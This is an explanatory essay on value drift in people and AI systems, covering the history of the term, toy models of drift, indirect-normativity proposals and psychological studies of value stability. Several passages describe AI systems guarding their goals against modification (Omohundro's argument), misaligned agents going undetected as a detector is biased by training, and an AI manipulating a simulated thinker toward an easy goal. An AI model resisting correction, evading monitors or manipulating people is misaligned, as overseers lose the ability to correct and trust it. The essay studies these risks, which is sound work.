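# Value drift in people and AI systems, and the plans it threatens

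## What value drift is and why long plans are exposed to it

Value drift is gradual change in what a person, a group or an AI system cares about. A student who plans to devote her life to helping the poor, but at forty-five mostly wants a quiet house, has probably undergone it. An AI system would also undergo it if it rewrote its own program many times and ended up pursuing a different goal. The term does not imply that the change is for better or worse.

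Value drift matters in practice because many plans take a long time to carry out. Someone may save now in order to give at sixty, or a crew may set out for a place it will take years to reach. Some proposals for safe AI involve much longer delays. They would hand a decision to simulated people who would think for thousands of years, or ask a whole society to put off its irreversible choices until it has worked out what is valuable. Such plans rely on the people who complete them still wanting roughly what the people who began them wanted, or having changed in ways that those earlier people would accept.

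### Four changes that look alike

A value is something that an agent cares about for its own sake and that keeps shaping the agent's choices as circumstances and information change. For example, someone might value the relief of suffering and make monthly payments to a malaria charity as a means to it. Decision theorists similarly distinguish intrinsic preferences, for things wanted in themselves, from extrinsic preferences, for things wanted because of what they bring. *Preference Change*, an article on decision and game theory, describes classical theories in which extrinsic preferences change only when beliefs do and intrinsic preferences never change. The article disputes that picture. Value drift is a change in intrinsic preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli, in a book also called *Preference Change*, survey models of how preferences change and ask how anyone can choose rationally while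 expecting their own preferences to change.

In real cases it is hard to tell which part has changed. Suppose a doctor gives a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity and stops after six years. Her bank statements would look the same under any of four explanations. She may no longer care about strangers abroad, which is a change in her values. She may care as much as ever but have read that the charity's bed nets go unused, which is a change in her beliefs about how to serve that value. Perhaps her bank closed the account that held the standing order and she never set up another, so she lost the habit but would be embarrassed by a reminder. Or she may have moved to a hospital where people admire holidays rather than giving, and be responding to the new incentives.

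The four cases differ in what would start the payments again. Good evidence about the nets would bring back the doctor who changed her belief. A reminder would be enough for the one who lost the habit, and a different circle of colleagues might bring back the one who followed the incentives. None of these would move the doctor who has stopped caring. Meissner (2018), in *Concrete Ways to Reduce Risks of Value Drift and Lifestyle Drift*, drew a similar but coarser distinction. He used "value drift" for internal changes in a person's values or motivation, and "lifestyle drift" for outward changes, such as a larger house or a more expensive wedding, that make the old values harder to act on.

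*Against Value Drift* (Alfrink, 2019) argues that shifting incentives explain most apparent value drift among committed altruists, leaving very little that is value drift proper. Commenters on the post replied with examples of people who had helped others against every local incentive, including Sophie Scholl, whom the Nazi state executed for distributing leaflets. One can always invent a hidden reward to explain such a case, but it adds nothing to the explanation that she cared.

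A more ordinary example from the same discussion is harder to classify. One commenter had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and noticed that extreme gaps in wealth no longer made her as angry, simply because she saw them every day and not because any argument had persuaded her. Another commenter replied that her values must be intact, since the change worried her. She asked whether someone who feels that she values distant people, but has stopped acting on it, still values them as much. The line between a lapsed habit and a changed value is unclear here, and it probably becomes less clear with time, since a lapse that nobody corrects for ten years can end as a changed value.

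### Endorsed and unendorsed change

An endorsed change is a change of values that the earlier self would accept if it knew what the change was and how it came about. Someone who finds that two of her values conflict, thinks about it for a year and puts one of them first has usually made an endorsed change. A blow to the head or a decade of propaganda usually produces an unendorsed one. How the change came about matters because an argument and exhaustion can leave a person with the same opinion.

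The later self's approval of her values is no evidence either way, because she would approve of them whether they came from reflection or from propaganda. Omohundro (2008) generalised this reasoning for machines, arguing that almost all self-improving systems with goals will protect their utility functions (the numerical rankings of outcomes that they act to maximise) from modification. They will do so because a future in which the system pursues some other goal scores badly by its present one. The argument applies to any goal, so a system that had already drifted would guard its new goal as firmly as it once guarded the old one.

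Those who hold the earlier values disapprove of the change nearly as automatically, and some writers have drawn a strong conclusion from this. Nesov (2010), in *Value Deathism*, argued that any change in the values of future agents, sudden or gradual, means that nobody will optimise the future for our values, and that a slow change only makes the loss easier to excuse. He was answering the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who were both less worried. Human values had always changed, and Hanson thought it acceptable, "if not ideal", for our descendants to differ from us as we differ from our ancestors.

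One commenter on Nesov's post objected that their present values already included a wish for people who had seen the future, and reflected on what they saw, to make the decisions in it. For someone with such values, revising them after reflection is no loss, even by the values they hold today. Nesov's conclusion then holds for unendorsed change but not for much of the rest. Another commenter gave the example of lending at interest, which our ancestors condemned but would, he thought, accept if they saw a modern economy. This example may not show a change in values. If the ancestors objected because they thought that lending ruined the poor, they had a false belief, and could come to accept lending without changing their values.

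The definition is hard to apply because a person has many earlier selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love grows through small steps, such as a smile, a coffee, and a dinner, none of them transformative. After some decades, the person has preferences and projects she could not have imagined at the start. Each week's self might have accepted the next week's small change, while the first self, shown the total change, would have recoiled or been delighted. For a long plan, the self that matters is normally the one who made it, and the fact that later selves accepted each small change doesn't mean she would have accepted the total.

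*Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of a woman whose present values may favour staying childless, but whose values as a mother would favour having the child. It is unclear which set of values should decide. Meissner's practical suggestion avoids this question. He advised altruists to write to their future selves and list the kinds of value change they would accept, such as those that come from being better informed, so that the later self cannot rationalise a change caused only by circumstances.

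### Where the term came from

Both "goal drift" and "value drift" turn up in 2008 in writing about AI systems that modify themselves. In August of that year Goertzel, in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, described an AI that starts with a certain top-level goal, revises its code in various ways and ends up with different goals through side effects that it never intended. He called that goal drift, offered some speculative mathematics, and left open how serious the problem was in practice. (Researchers who test AI agents now use "goal drift" more narrowly, for an agent's departure, during a long task, from the goal it was given.)

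A few months later Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long online debate about how fast a self-improving AI might become more capable. One of Yudkowsky's posts, *What I Think, If Not Why*, contains an early use of "value drift". By default, he expected an AI to improve itself haphazardly, through changes that are gains on balance but "may introduce value drift", until it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes leave its values alone. Its values then freeze for good. Drift therefore ends in lock-in, a state in which the values or institutions that govern the future can no longer be changed. In this case, chance has determined the values that are locked in. Yudkowsky wanted instead an AI that could modify itself a billion times in sequence without losing a guarantee on its values.

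By 2018 effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, were using the phrase in a more personal sense. In *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, Savoie (2018) defined it as people becoming less motivated over time to do altruistic things, and explicitly excluded switching from one cause to another. He was interested in how drift affects planning. If drift is rare, spending eight years building skills and credentials before taking an altruistic job may be a good plan, and keeping money for future donations in a savings account is nearly as good as putting it in a donor-advised fund, where it can go only to charity. Both plans lose much of their value if drift is common.

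The two uses differ in ways that cause problems when figures from one are applied to the other. Savoie's term covers change in only one direction, so a banker who becomes generous at thirty has not drifted in his sense, though her values have changed. Most of what he and others could count was also behaviour. Such a count is better called a drop-out rate, the share of people who stop acting on a commitment in a given period, whatever the reason, and it combines all four of the doctor's stories.

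In AI safety, value drift can mean change in any direction, usually judged against what the designers intended. *Value Drift*, a short 2024 wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes it as values or goals changing over time, often in unintended ways, in both people and AI systems. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider the stronger hypothesis that an AI system that starts out aligned with its developers' aims will generally drift out of alignment after enough modifications, even if the developers select for alignment using fixed and unreliable measures. They call the evidence mixed and think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, but leave it open for more capable ones.

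### Three illustrations

Whether a plan can survive drift depends on how the drift accumulates. The three models here use simple arithmetic and invented rates to illustrate how much this matters.

**Constant loss.** Suppose that everyone who holds a value has the same chance of losing it each year, and that nobody regains it. If the yearly chance is r, the share who still hold the value after n years is (1 − r) to the power n. At 2% a year, 82% keep it after ten years, which most organisers would call a success, and 13% after a hundred. At 0.1% a year, a rate that looks negligible over a human life, about 0.005% keep it after 10,000 years, or about one in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly loss would have to be below about 0.007%, a rate that researchers studying living people could not distinguish from zero.

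People drift at different rates. Suppose half of a group loses members at 20% a year and the other half at 1%. The group as a whole loses 10.5% in the first year, but only about 3% in the eleventh, because most of the fast leavers have gone by then. Projecting the first year's rate forward would suggest that a third of the group remains after ten years and under 4% after thirty, when the true shares are 51% and 37%. Early rates therefore overstate later ones. Nobody in this group has become more committed, so a falling drop-out rate doesn't prove that commitment grows with time. Even a 1% yearly loss removes almost everyone eventually, leaving one in 23,000 of the steady half after a thousand years.

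Clymer and his co-authors simulated a related effect with 10,000 AI agents, each with its own probability of becoming misaligned at every step. The simulation replaced detectable misaligned agents with aligned ones whose traits came from the current population. Fast drifters disappeared, the expected time before an agent drifted rose steadily, and the aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But misaligned agents that were undetectable stayed. When the simulation started with fewer slow drifters, more hidden misalignment built up before the drift slowed.

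This kind of selection can also change a group's values when none of its members change their minds. *The Future of Values* points out that even if parents could one day give their children exactly their own values, humanity's values would still shift over generations because some parents have more children than others.

In the first two models, a value is either kept or lost. Many values change by degrees, and these are better modeled as a point on a line that moves one unit left or right each year, depending on a coin toss. Because the steps partly cancel, the typical distance from the start (strictly, the standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of steps. It is 10 units after 100 steps and 100 units after 10,000, and it keeps growing without limit.

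If something pulls the point back by a tenth of its distance from the start before each new step, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 units, because the pull gets stronger as the point moves away and the random pushes do not. The typical distance is about the same after a million steps as after 100. If V is the variance, the square of the typical distance, each step turns V into 0.81V + 1, so V levels off at 1/0.19, or about 5.3. Even a pull of 1% a step limits the typical distance to about 7 units.

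An anchor is anything that acts on values in this way, such as friends, institutions, feedback from the world, or a written record of what one used to think. The model gives a strong reason to have one, because over a long period a weak anchor that lasts keeps values closer to where they began than a slow rate of drift with no anchor does. An anchor also works fairly well when the push is always in the same direction. With a bias of 0.1 unit a step, the free walk is off by 1,000 units on average after 10,000 steps, while the anchored one settles 1 unit from where it began.

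But the model depends on the anchor staying fixed. If a circle of friends all drift together, the group will pull each member towards its current values, even if those are far from where it started. An anchor also resists every change from the starting values, including changes people endorse, and one strong enough to stop all drift would stop people from learning that they had been wrong.

A person or an instrument has to detect drift before anything can correct it. In another of their toy models, Clymer and colleagues trained a system partly on the reading of a misalignment detector, and the training gradually biased the detector itself. The system could end up half misaligned while the detector still showed full alignment, so the corrective pull remained but had nothing to act on. Anyone making a plan that depends on what people or machines will want much later therefore has to ask what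 changes their values, what holds those values in place, and who would notice if they drifted.

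## Simulated people who think for thousands of years

Nobody has a list of what is good that most people would trust, and a powerful AI system that pursued a flawed list could do lasting harm. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, avoids the list by setting the AI's goal as whatever people would conclude after idealised reflection. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of the values that a rational agent would hold under ideal conditions. The designers can be wrong about ethics today and still get a good result, provided that the reflection corrects their mistakes. But if values drift during the reflection, the AI will act on the drifted values.

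### One person, one computer and a very long time

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the idea into a precise definition. Christiano argued that because humanity was under threat of catastrophe, it made sense to concentrate on survival and leave the philosophy to a hypothetical person with more time. The AI's goal would be whatever she eventually decided on.

The construction starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain, accurate enough to predict what she would think and do in situations she has never met. The model also has to preserve her values. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) uses hunger to show why this is hard. Hunger makes the essay's writer less charitable and less clear-headed, so a good model might leave it out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, also seems to be part of how empathy develops,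 and someone who could never go hungry might gradually stop caring that others do. Whether to include hunger is therefore a moral choice for whoever builds the model, even though it looks like an engineering one.

The next step is to create a virtual setting where the model can live and use a powerful computer. The setting lacks the things that normally keep her values stable, unless the designer supplies substitutes.

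She then deliberates for centuries or far longer. During this time her values have to stay the same or undergo only endorsed change. People who discussed the proposal expected that she might enhance her mind or build AI systems inside the simulation to help her. Each such step hands the work to a successor whose values also have to be right.

When she has finished, she types a formal definition of a utility function at a virtual terminal. Even if she has reached a sound view of ethics, she must still care enough about the people outside to use it for their benefit. After ten thousand years, those people would be about as remote from her as the first farmers are from us.

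Finally, the AI acts to maximize her utility function. It never runs the simulation, which would take far too much computing, so it has to reason about what the result would be. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the utility function to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define but which nobody could count. Drift is harder to catch when no simulation runs, because nobody can read a transcript from year 500 to see whether the thinker has become strange.

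Maximising also makes small errors serious. The essay cites Goodhart's law, that a measure which tracks a goal fairly well stops tracking it once someone optimises hard for the measure. A thinker whose values had shifted only slightly might write down a function close to the right one, but a world that scored as high as possible on it could still be very far from what she first wanted.

The AI might also influence the thinker. The AI does better by its own measure if she writes down a goal that is easy to achieve. If she tries to predict the AI while making up her mind, its likely behaviour helps shape her decision. One suggested safeguard was to have the simulation accept no input from the AI and run no copy of it. But a thinker who had grown powerful enough might decide to reason about the AI anyway, so this safeguard also depends on her judgement late in the process.

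Christiano claimed that his construction was, as far as he knew, the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think the construction was "an adequate solution to the AI control problem", and he told readers elsewhere that they would not want to run an AI with these values.

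### Thinking that changes the thinker

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in 2019 to all proposals in which an idealised self thinks for ten thousand years. He had encountered the common defence that designing a safe AI takes an enormous amount of thought anyway, so there can be nothing wrong with having a simulated copy of oneself do some of it.

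Armstrong replied that the defence fails to distinguish two kinds of thinking. Some thinking solves a problem without much changing the thinker's values, while other thinking changes what the thinker cares about. He compared two ways to use simulated copies of himself. In the first, a single copy ponders morality for ten thousand years, after which the AI does whatever he would have done. In the second, ten copies spend a subjective week each on ten theorems and return proofs or counter-examples. He thought the first was very likely to cause value drift and the second was much safer.

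Most real requests would lie somewhere in between. Armstrong wrote that a theory of human values would ideally separate safe requests from dangerous ones, but that common sense about a few features could help in the meantime. He named the length of the thinking, the nature of the problem and the amount of information that comes back.

His two examples differ on all of these. The moral thinker has ten thousand years in which to change, about half a million times as long as the week each mathematician has. Working on a theorem gives a copy little reason to reconsider whether cruelty is wrong, but a question about morality may require it. True-or-false verdicts on ten theorems amount to ten bits, and anyone can check a proof line by line without trusting the person who wrote it. A utility function for a powerful AI may be any length, and the only known way to test whether it is right is to think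 more about ethics.

Each guide has exceptions. A week of cruelty could change a person more than ten years of number theory would, and a single bit is dangerous if it decides whether to switch on a particular AI. A larger problem is that all three guides count against the task indirect normativity is meant for. People need the simulated philosopher only if they don't already know what to value, and in that case they want her to be able to change her mind. One commenter on Armstrong's post was happy to restrict a long-lived copy to a single well-defined problem, but made an exception for the foundations of ethics, where he probably wanted some of the copy's values to change. In another discussion, Armstrong proposed that people work out the problems about values early, while they still agree with themselves, and leave the technical ones to their simulated successors. That is sensible, but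 it leaves people to do most of the work Christiano hoped to delegate.

The same commenter pointed out that someone who declines to act on what she would conclude after N years has to act on what she concludes sooner, with less thought. Another commenter worried less about values drifting than about values becoming fixed. Some people form their values in youth and then defend them for the rest of their lives regardless of experience, and a mind that ran for ten thousand years might do the same.

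To make the simulated setting vivid, Armstrong also compared it to locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and seeing what they came up with. Everyone in the field would notice the flaws in that plan at once. Researchers today work within several institutional cultures, get criticism from colleagues and the wider world, and stay in touch with the culture around them, which keeps their moral sense grounded. But people who would reject the house accept a simulation that removes the same things, because the word "simulation" makes them think abstractly. Armstrong expected the simulation to be stranger than the house, and he did not know how he would react to learning that someone could adjust his emotions or tiredness from outside. He thought such a project was possible, but only with long planning and the help of plenty of psychologists and some anthropologists.

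The comparison helpfully makes the idea less abstract, but it is an intuition and gives no rate of drift. Records of real crews shut in together for long periods are better evidence than imagination about the first year or two, but no record covers even a hundred of the ten thousand years.

### Seven steps from altruism to the end of life

A copy who went mad would be easy to recognise as a failure, but Armstrong had earlier described a failure in which the thinker stays sane and has a reason for every change. He was criticising coherent extrapolated volition, a different form of indirect normativity.

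*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this fuller sense his volition, and finding it means working out what Fred would choose if he knew more. That is easy with the boxes, but harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how to program a benevolent AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he had become.

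Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should first work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where these wishes agree. With the last condition, Yudkowsky ruled out working out what someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell, since people normally form their characters among other people. His later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a shorter definition, in which people know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments as fast as it can, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. He meant the proposal only for developers who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated target.

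The argument for extrapolating people's values is that people have improved morally and presumably still have room to improve. Yudkowsky asked which present customs might horrify our descendants as slavery horrifies us, and wanted an AI to find out before it made anything permanent.

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) accepted that people want to be better but doubted that this makes their extrapolated selves trustworthy. He imagined himself as the first in a series of Armstrongs, each free to change his own motives.

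The real Armstrong would like to be more altruistic and to value other people more. The second Armstrong has made that change and wants to go further, so he makes himself perfectly impartial between human beings and starts to care more about animals. The third can't see why humans should rank above animals, and extends equal concern to every sentient creature. The fourth is troubled that sentience has no sharp boundary, so he includes all living things. The fifth sees that life has no sharp boundary either, since viruses are a borderline case, and resolves to value whatever is worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth can't say what makes a thing worthwhile, so he values everything. The seventh sees animals eating one another and damaging valuable rocks, and decides that the right course is to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

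Armstrong said only that this could happen, and that many other chains were possible. He argued that a person may trust the self he wants to be to act rightly without trusting that self to want to become the right person next. He also didn't think the seventh Armstrong's values were better for having developed from his own. Torture, he wrote, could probably make him accept any values, so the fact that some process leads from his values to others is no reason to endorse the others.

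The commenters disagreed about which step in the chain goes wrong. Manfred objected to the first, arguing that "more altruism" is something people feel they ought to say and does not specify a definite change. Another commenter, lukstafi, could follow the chain almost to the end but objected that valuing everything does not mean valuing everything equally, so the last Armstrong would still have to justify the destruction. Yudkowsky joked that he would show the chain to the AI as an example of what not to do, and the AI would then ask him to name the first forbidden step and the general rule against it. In a follow-up joke by cousin_it, the programmer asks the AI to make him clever enough to answer, and the AI asks for a general rule to decide which upgrades are safe.

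Several people proposed rules that might stop the chain. One was that each Armstrong should persuade his predecessor before the process moves on. This would catch sudden jumps, but in Armstrong's story every version chooses the next, so the chain would pass. Another was to let the original Armstrong veto the final result. That would stop the chain, but as nigerweiss observed, it would also stop moral growth, since a committed racist would veto any version of himself that had given up racism. As a compromise, nigerweiss suggested allowing only two or three steps from the present self and letting people revise the limit later. But whoever revises the limit has already taken those steps, and a series of small extensions could still lead to the seventh Armstrong.

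Carinthium proposed simulating an argument between the first and the last Armstrong to see whether the first was persuaded. Viliam_Bur asked how the AI would tell persuasion from hypnosis, since the last Armstrong might consider hypnosis a polite way to save time. Carinthium then ruled out any method that the other party would call brainwashing if he had all the facts. Another commenter replied that deciding which facts matter morally is a large part of what the AI was supposed to work out.

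The best argument against the veto came from Lukas_Gloor. He imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses rights to black people because the same reasoning would also give rights to women, which he finds absurd. Gloor agreed that Armstrong's chain was ridiculous, but on the grounds that the reasoning at each step was bad. He thought the first Armstrong should have no vote on the conclusion until he had gone through the arguments. This seems right about single arguments, since a repellent conclusion is a reason to check the steps but does not by itself show that one of them is wrong. But an AI that extrapolates a person for millennia would produce arguments too long for that person to go through, so they would have to trust the AI's claim that each step was sound.

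Yudkowsky's 2004 essay already contained a partial defence. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. Fred would accept the truth about the boxes at once, but the wishes of a very remote self might be incomprehensible to him. Yudkowsky suggested giving distant selves a strong power to warn but only a weak power to command. If our remote descendants attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, we have a fair reason to stop anyone from destroying it, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. Under this rule, the seventh Armstrong could forbid things but could not order the destruction of life.

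That would help, though prohibitions can also do a lot of harm. A ban on new births, for example, would get the seventh Armstrong most of the way to his goal within about a century. Yudkowsky came to treat these rules as optional before he finished the essay, because he worried that including them in the starting design would make it too hard for humanity to replace that design with a better one.

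### Leaving the defences to the simulated people

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to AI safety discussions, asked Armstrong in 2019 why anyone had to solve value drift now. He suggested that the simulated person could spend the first few years working out how to protect herself from drift, then use that protection for the rest of the run. If five years were enough, that would be 0.05% of a ten-thousand-year run. Dai thought another problem was more urgent. A person thinking alone would probably go mad within a few years, so the designers would need a group with workable social arrangements from its first day.

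In a related discussion, someone developed the idea of leaving the defences to the people inside the simulation. These people could seal off part of the process and inspect it from outside, just as critics today inspect the whole proposal. The final result would then have none of the faults they could foresee.

Armstrong was not reassured, because he had found several of the faults himself after other people had failed to anticipate them. A group that lacked him, or whoever would notice the next fault, might never look for it, or might find it only after its members had altered themselves. Adding many different people makes it more likely that someone will notice a fault, but also makes the group harder to govern. Armstrong expected to fail at guarding his own values with only what was available inside the simulation, but he thought social arrangements might succeed.

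Dai conceded that the designers cannot leave everything to the group, since they have to decide who joins, how the members communicate, how a divided group arrives at one answer, and when it may change its own rules. If they choose badly, the group may go wrong before it can repair itself. Dai's proposal still helps, because the designers only have to get the founding rules and the first few years right, rather than all ten thousand. But the defences that the group adopts must then last for the remaining years, without being so strict that they lock in whatever its members believed in the first few.

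He also replied that the real world will soon be an alien place that changes people's values anyway, so a virtual environment might not have to be very good to be better than the real one. In his view, the way to minimise risk would be to move into one as early as possible and work on further safeguards from there.

The comparison is fair, and it is a reason not to treat ordinary life as a safe baseline. Designers of a simulated refuge could leave out advertising and propaganda, which nobody can remove from the real world. But this argument supports a short stay in a well-made refuge much more than a stay of ten thousand years. Also, if technology makes the world alien before anyone can build the refuge, the people who enter will bring any changes the outside world has already made to their values. In the real world, people's values drift in different directions, so some people remain who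 can criticise the rest. A simulated group instead sends a single answer to an AI that acts on it.

Another commenter described a refuge. Suppose a careful project is one week ahead of its reckless competitors, but its team needs five more years to think. Its AI can predict what the team would do in a simulated environment, so it simulates them at roughly 260 times normal speed in a virtual copy of a pleasant town. The shops stay stocked, the water runs and the internet works without anyone maintaining them. At least thirty people live there, and ideally a few hundred, including many friends and relatives.

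This plan addresses the complaint about the locked house quite well, since it gives people company and leisure for a period that humans routinely live through. Its author agreed that anything much longer than a present lifespan would be dangerous. But the residents would rely on one another to keep their values stable, and could all drift together. The plan also needs an AI that will fill in thousands of details of the town without using any of them to manipulate the residents. The commenter thought this was not an especially hard requirement, but the team would have to trust an AI to create its surroundings while still working out how to trust one with its goals.

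### Whether long reflection converges

Christiano relied instead on convergence. In a later exchange about how to infer human values, he said his approach was to let reflection continue until one could expect it to have converged adequately. On this view, it matters little if a thinker holds odd opinions for centuries, as long as she has given them up by the end.

One commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post suggested testing for this by running many copies of a person with slightly different starting conditions, some for a week and some for up to ten thousand years, and measuring how closely their answers agree before anyone reads them. Scattered answers would be a clear warning, because if small differences at the start lead copies to different moralities, no one has much reason to accept any single copy's morality.

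Agreement is harder to interpret, because the simulation itself could produce it. Suppose that each simulated year a thinker keeps 99% of her current position and moves 1% of the way towards whatever her surroundings favour. After a thousand years, her original values account for about 0.004% of her position. Two thinkers who began 100 units apart would end less than a hundredth of a unit apart, because both would have converged on the preferences built into the simulation. Armstrong made the general point in the comments on his 2013 post, writing that if a great many starting points lead to only a few end states, the process determines the outcome more than the initial values do. cousin_it replied that such convergence might also mean that there is an objective morality. Another commenter, gjm, saw no flaw in having few endpoints, since most searches for a best answer have many possible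 starting points but few acceptable results.

Varying the person's starting state therefore can't decide between these readings. Varying the setting would be more informative. The thinker could have different company, live under different rules and learn things in a different order. If the answers stayed the same across very different settings, that would be some evidence that careful people tend to reach them. If they changed with the setting, the designer would in effect have chosen them. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2004, that different initial definitions of volition might settle into different stable results or might all reach essentially the same one. He thought the AI might survey the possibilities.

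The little that is known suggests that simulated people's environment would affect their values. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter argued that people's basic norms leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that their environment, especially the status games they play, does much to shape those views. Another commenter, under Armstrong's 2013 post, remarked that nobody can absorb all the facts, so an AI must choose which to present, and a hundred heartwarming stories would leave a person caring more about others than a hundred stories of people behaving badly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* allows that everyone might eventually recognize the true morality, but declines to stake the future of sentient life on that possibility.

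Waiting until the thinker stops changing has another problem. A mind can stop changing because it has found the answer or because it can no longer take in new considerations, and an observer may be unable to tell which. No experiment bears directly on this, since no person has reflected for even two hundred years.

### Handing the decision to people in ordinary life

By 2021 Christiano had become more wary of hypothetical people unlike any who exist. In a report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people cannot check), he and his co-authors defined the AI's goal differently. A person today hands the judgement to someone in a possible future, that person hands it on in turn, and the last person decides what is good. All of them live in the real world, protected by their AI, although they may consult simulations.

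When a reader asked what was wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano named two problems. His main concern was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. His more minor concern was that the hypothetical humans would be very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. He said that ideally nobody in the new chain could tell that they were part of a procedure for defining a goal.

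The change removes much of what Armstrong disliked about the simulation. People in the chain keep their families, critics and surroundings, and nobody spends thousands of years at a terminal. But they still pass the decision along one link at a time, and each link has only the approval of the one before it, as with the seven Armstrongs. Ordinary life may make each step smaller and saner, but it doesn't guarantee where the chain will end. The real world may also be strange by then, as Dai expected.

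The reader also asked how anyone could learn what the last person thinks about the present, since she would be occupied with her own life. Someone would have to copy her into a virtual room and explain the situation, and the copy would know that she was in a procedure. Christiano proposed asking people only what they want for their own future. If the AI could not give them that, it would treat this path as a failure and choose a different one at the start.

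Christiano doubted that the strongest form of this could work. Someone late in the chain may grow wiser and see that an earlier step was a mistake. If she reports it, the AI will avoid the path that led to her and she will never exist, so she has a motive to say she is satisfied. Christiano thought that if she regrets the early deliberation itself, every approach of this kind has the same problem.

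## Crews in long isolation

Armstrong's locked house has real counterparts. Space agencies have sealed volunteers in mock spacecraft for as long as 520 days, and crews on the International Space Station spend months with a few colleagues they cannot get away from. Psychologists have given some of these people the same questionnaire about their values every month. The samples are tiny, and the results mean little without a baseline for how much people's values change in ordinary life.

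### How psychologists measure values

Most of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten values, which he treats as goals that people find desirable across many situations. Self-direction is independent thought and action, stimulation is excitement and novelty, and hedonism is pleasure for oneself. Achievement is success by society's standards, and power is status and control over people and resources. Security is safety and stability, conformity is restraining impulses that might upset others, and tradition is respecting the customs of one's culture or religion. Benevolence is concern for the welfare of people one deals with often, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature.

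Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle according to how well their goals fit together. Power and universalism conflict, for example, because it is hard to dominate people and also protect everyone's welfare (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*). Self-direction also conflicts with conformity, while benevolence sits next to universalism because the two support each other. In the four longitudinal studies behind *The structure of intraindividual value change*, when one value became more important to people, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell.

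Respondents to the questionnaire read descriptions of imaginary people and rate on a six-point scale how much each one is like them, rather than naming their own values. *Personal values and crew compatibility* (Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, 2011) used a version with 21 of these portraits with a crew. One begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him", and a man who recognises himself in it scores high on self-direction.

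Some people rate every value highly, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores. The adjusted scores measure how important each value is to that person relative to their other values. A value's adjusted score can fall because another value has come to matter more, even if the person cares about the first as much as ever.

Rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another between two measurements. It is a correlation, so 1 means that nobody has changed places and 0 means that the first ranking does not help predict the second. If a wave of burglaries made everyone in a town more concerned about security by the same amount, rank-order stability would be perfect even though everybody had changed. The average change would show that shift, but it would be zero if half the town became keener on adventure and the other half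 became less keen by the same amount. A third measure, profile stability, compares how one person ranks their own values at two dates.

### How much ordinary adults change

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, with seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The rank-order stability of their values averaged 0.44 over the whole period, which seems low if values are supposed to guide a person's life.

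But the correlation was only 0.53 between the first survey and the second, a year later. If people had changed rank at that rate every year, the correlation after twelve years would have been below 0.001. Most of the shortfall must therefore be noise or passing fluctuation, which is unsurprising because the survey measured some values with only one or two items. If the noise is about the same in both comparisons, dividing the twelve-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.53 puts the stability of the underlying values over the other eleven years at roughly 0.83. By that estimate, most adults keep roughly the same rank relative to others for a decade.

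Shorter studies have similar results. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite correlations that average 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Milfont, Milojev and Sibley surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders over three years and found that their priorities were highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values (security, conformity and tradition), whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

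Values changed little on average in the Dutch panel, and mostly among the young. The youngest generation, whose members were about 21 in 2008, came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. Their largest shift, in stimulation, was about half a point on a seven-point scale over twelve years. The changes were smaller in each older generation, and hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change in any of them.

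The 1,599 people who answered the survey for twelve years were only about a quarter of those who had answered in 2008, and their values may be steadier than those of people who dropped out. Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalysed the panel with 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70, including many who answered only once or twice. They also found more change among younger adults, and universalism became relatively more important throughout adult life. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels and found that values go on developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before it. This baseline rests on fairly little research. A systematic review, *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, found 19 publications on 25 adult samples.

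People seem to be poor at forecasting even this modest change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older said they had changed over the last ten. The older group reported more change than the younger group predicted, and this held from early adulthood into old age. The psychologists called this the end of history illusion, because people seem to think they have just finished developing. The comparison depends partly on memory, so the gap could also appear if people exaggerate how different they used to be. If the illusion is real, it is a problem for any long plan, because the person making the plan will tend to expect too little drift.

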